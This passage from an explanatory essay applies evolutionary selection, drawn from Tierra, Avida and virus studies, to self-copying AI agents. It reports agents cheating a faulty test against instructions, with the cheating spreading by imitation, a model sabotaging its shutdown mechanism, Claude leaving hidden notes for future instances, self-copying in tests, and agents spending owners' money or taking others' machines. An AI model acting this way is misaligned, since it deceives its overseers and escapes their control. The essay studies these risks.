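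Other programs then evolved so that a parasite running their code copied them instead of itself. These programs drove the parasites to extinction, and smaller programs that could copy themselves only in groups took over. Cheats of just 27 instructions later invaded these groups.

In runs that favoured small programs, the shortest one that could copy itself had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps per copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. This shrinkage depended on how Ray divided processor time. Equal time for every program favours short ones, because they finish copying sooner. When Ray favoured long programs instead, they usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000.

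Parasites also kept some weaker competitors alive. Ray started one community with self-copying programs of 20 different sizes and switched off mutation. After 30 million steps, only eight sizes remained. When he added one kind of parasite to the same community, 16 remained, including the parasite. Attacks that hit the most common type hardest can stop it from taking over. A fast-growing population of AI agents might lose part of its advantage in the same way if its success attracted thieves or regulators.

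### Functions that earn their keep

Tierra's programs gained nothing from useful work. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, rewarded such work in a similar system called Avida. They began with a program of 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and the rest did nothing. Programs competed for energy, which let them run more instructions, and could get more of it by performing any of nine logical operations. The simplest doubled a program's energy, and the hardest, which checks where two strings of ones and zeros agree, multiplied it by 32.

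| Operations that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved the hardest operation |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| Only the hardest | 50 | 0 |

In the population the researchers studied most closely, the first program to perform the hardest operation had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed the ability. The ability nevertheless lasted for the rest of the experiment, because programs that lost it received much less energy and made fewer copies.

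Without the reward, the mutation that first produced the operation would have been harmful in 20 of the 23 successful populations, because it also disrupted simpler operations or slowed copying. A function survives if it leads to more copies than it prevents, which explains both why Avida's programs kept a complex function and why Spiegelman's RNA lost its genes. The comparison with domestication suggests that AI systems that people select for their usefulness are in a similar position to Avida's programs.

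The 50 populations in the last row could earn a reward only at the end. They tended to have shorter programs and faster generations, and on average they tried more variants than populations that could earn all nine rewards. But selection did not preserve the simpler operations they could have built on, because those operations earned nothing. An agent that plans ahead could keep an unprofitable ability for a later reward.

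### Slower copiers that tolerate mutation

A slower copier can win if it loses fewer of its copies. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) reports on 40 pairs of populations. Both populations in a pair had the same ancestor and environment, but one evolved at four times the other's mutation rate. In 12 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the main type from the high-mutation population. When these types competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower one won in all 12 pairs once the rate was high enough.

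The slower types were better at tolerating mutations. Suppose a fast design makes three copies per generation and any mutation is fatal, while a slow design makes two and only a fifth of mutations are fatal. If a fraction u of copies mutates and the survivors work normally, the designs multiply by

3 × (1 − u) and 2 × (1 − 0.2u)

The fast design grows faster until u reaches about 38%, and the slow one grows faster beyond that.

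*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) found the same reversal in two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. One population grew faster under normal conditions. The other outcompeted it when the researchers added more than about 30 micrograms per millilitre of fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations. The researchers estimated that the average harmful mutation did about seven times as much damage in the faster-growing population.

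Tolerance of mutations can also evolve in neural networks. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, fatal mutations became rarer during the experiment, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common.

An exact copy of an AI model contains no mutations, but users retrain models and agents may change as they learn. If these changes often cause failures, a design that tolerates them could outgrow one that copies itself faster but breaks easily. The growth rate in the share equation therefore has to include losses from these failures. But a tolerant design that spent resources on other goals, such as music, would still lose share to an equally tolerant one that did not.

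### Who copies AI agents today

Copying a present AI can mean duplicating the trained model, which is a large file of numbers, or starting a new session in which the model works on a task. Many developers keep the file on their own servers and charge customers a usage fee for sessions. Others publish it, and Hadfield and Koh point out that anyone can then download the model and modify it. Users who run a downloaded model pay for hardware and electricity instead.

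*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how easily people can start agents in large numbers. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session that submitted work as one agent. About 16,000 of these sessions used the same OpenAI model. Two smaller, freely available models ran on a single graphics processor. The experimenter decided how many agents to run, and no agent had an income it could use to start another.

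Income from commercial agents goes to the people and firms that run them or sell access to them. In September 2025, Hadfield and Koh wrote that AI agents had no equivalent of the legal identity and registration that people and companies use to make contracts and go to court. They describe two ways to change this. Governments could require every agent to have a registered person or company responsible for its actions. Alternatively, the law could treat agents as legal persons, as it does companies, and give them assets that a court could seize.

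Under the first system, an agent could earn millions and still own nothing. The second would let it build up its own capital, as the AI owners in Korinek's models do. An agent can also control money it doesn't own. If it has access to its owner's account, it may be able to spend the balance on its own goals, whether or not that is legal.

We know little about what AI agents would do with property if they could own it. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models make consistent choices, as a textbook consumer would. Other researchers dispute that the models' preferences are stable or that developers can reliably steer them. Few studies have examined whether the models' beliefs are stable.

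Training can also change behavior it wasn't meant to change. In one experiment that Hadfield and Koh mention, researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model then suggested that a user who was having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. An exact copy of a file is therefore the same model, but its sessions may not all pursue the same goal in new circumstances.

Hadfield and Koh suggest that an agent might deliberately change its own preferences so that its future self serves its present goal better. For example, an agent that wants music might make itself love growth so that it competes harder. But it would then need some way to restore its old goal, because its future self might no longer want music.

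### Habits that spread by example

Vaid's experiments show that a trait can spread among agents without any of them reproducing. The trait was reward hacking, which here meant cheating to pass an automatic check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could respond honestly by submitting a correct program that failed the test or by reporting the fault. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

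When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds.

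Cheats gained no more successors than honest agents, so the whole increase comes from the last term of the Price equation, which measures changes in the trait itself.

Imitation of this kind could in principle protect a non-reproducing goal. In the first section's example, selection reduces the spender's share s by about 0.01 × s × (1 − s) a year. If growers in contact with spenders sometimes adopt their goal, and this adds 0.02 × s × (1 − s) a year, the spender's share would instead rise from 1% to 50% in about 460 years.

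Imitation could just as easily spread the grower's goal. The agents in Vaid's experiments were most likely to copy behaviour that seemed to have succeeded. In one comparison, 96% copied a cheat recorded as accepted, but only 68% did so when the record also included an audit reversing that decision. If agents copy whoever seems to be getting richer, imitation will reinforce selection for growth.

The cheating in the networks did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents went on to a new problem within the same conversation, and 70% cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%.

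Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming problems and never changed the models. A habit could affect long-run resource shares only if it entered something that outlasts a session, such as a shared memory or the data used to train later models. It is an open question whether the habit would persist there.

### Agents that pay for their own copies

None of these experiments can show what share of resources a non-reproducing goal would keep in the long run. RNA molecules and the programs in Tierra cannot plan to expand first and spend later, and experimenters decide how much enzyme or processor time is available. Present AI agents can plan, but their own spending does not determine how many successors they have. A better test would use agents that keep their earnings, pay for their own copies and differ in how much they spend on other goals.

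Researchers disagree about how close such agents are to existing. In their dispute with Boudry over feral AI, Müller and colleagues pointed out that some AI systems have copied themselves to other computers in controlled tests.

A self-supporting agent must earn enough to pay for its computing and for a successor before someone shuts it down. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent earns $60 a day, costs $48 a day to run and lasts 20 days on average, and that setting up another copy costs $60. Over its lifetime, the agent makes a profit of $240, enough for four new copies. It could spend three quarters of that profit on a non-reproducing goal, such as making music, and still replace itself.

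But the copies compete for the same work, so their pay falls as they multiply. Growth stops when pay falls to $51 a day. At that pay, an agent that spends nothing on music makes just enough profit over its life to pay for one successor. An agent that spent three quarters of its profit on music could pay for only a quarter of a successor on average, so its lineage would die out.

Self-supporting agents would also compete with agents that firms run openly. If nobody is trying to shut down a firm's agents, the firm doesn't have to keep replacing them and can charge little more than $48 a day. A self-supporting agent that needs $51 a day would lose its customers to the firm unless it got cheaper computing, perhaps by using other people's machines without permission, or did work that firms refuse. A model may therefore be able to copy itself long before it can support a growing population of copies.

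The case for expecting such agents soon rests partly on how much they might earn. Hadfield and Koh quote a proposed goal for an AI agent of turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent that could do this could easily pay for computing. However, it would normally work for whoever supplied the $100,000, and it would need customers and suppliers willing to deal with an agent that has no legal identity.

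Some agents have also acted in ways that could make them harder to remove. In tests that Hadfield and Koh describe, an OpenAI model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism, and Anthropic's Claude tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. These tests are evidence that agents may resist removal, but they don't show that agents could earn enough to keep themselves running.

In 1991, Ray was already worried that self-copying programs that evolved on real machines could be hard to eradicate, which is partly why he ran Tierra on a simulated computer. In the example, agents that last 200 days instead of 20 can replace themselves on only $48.30 a day, so firms can barely undercut them. The population would then be much more likely to survive, but competition between the copies would still leave them nothing to spend on music.
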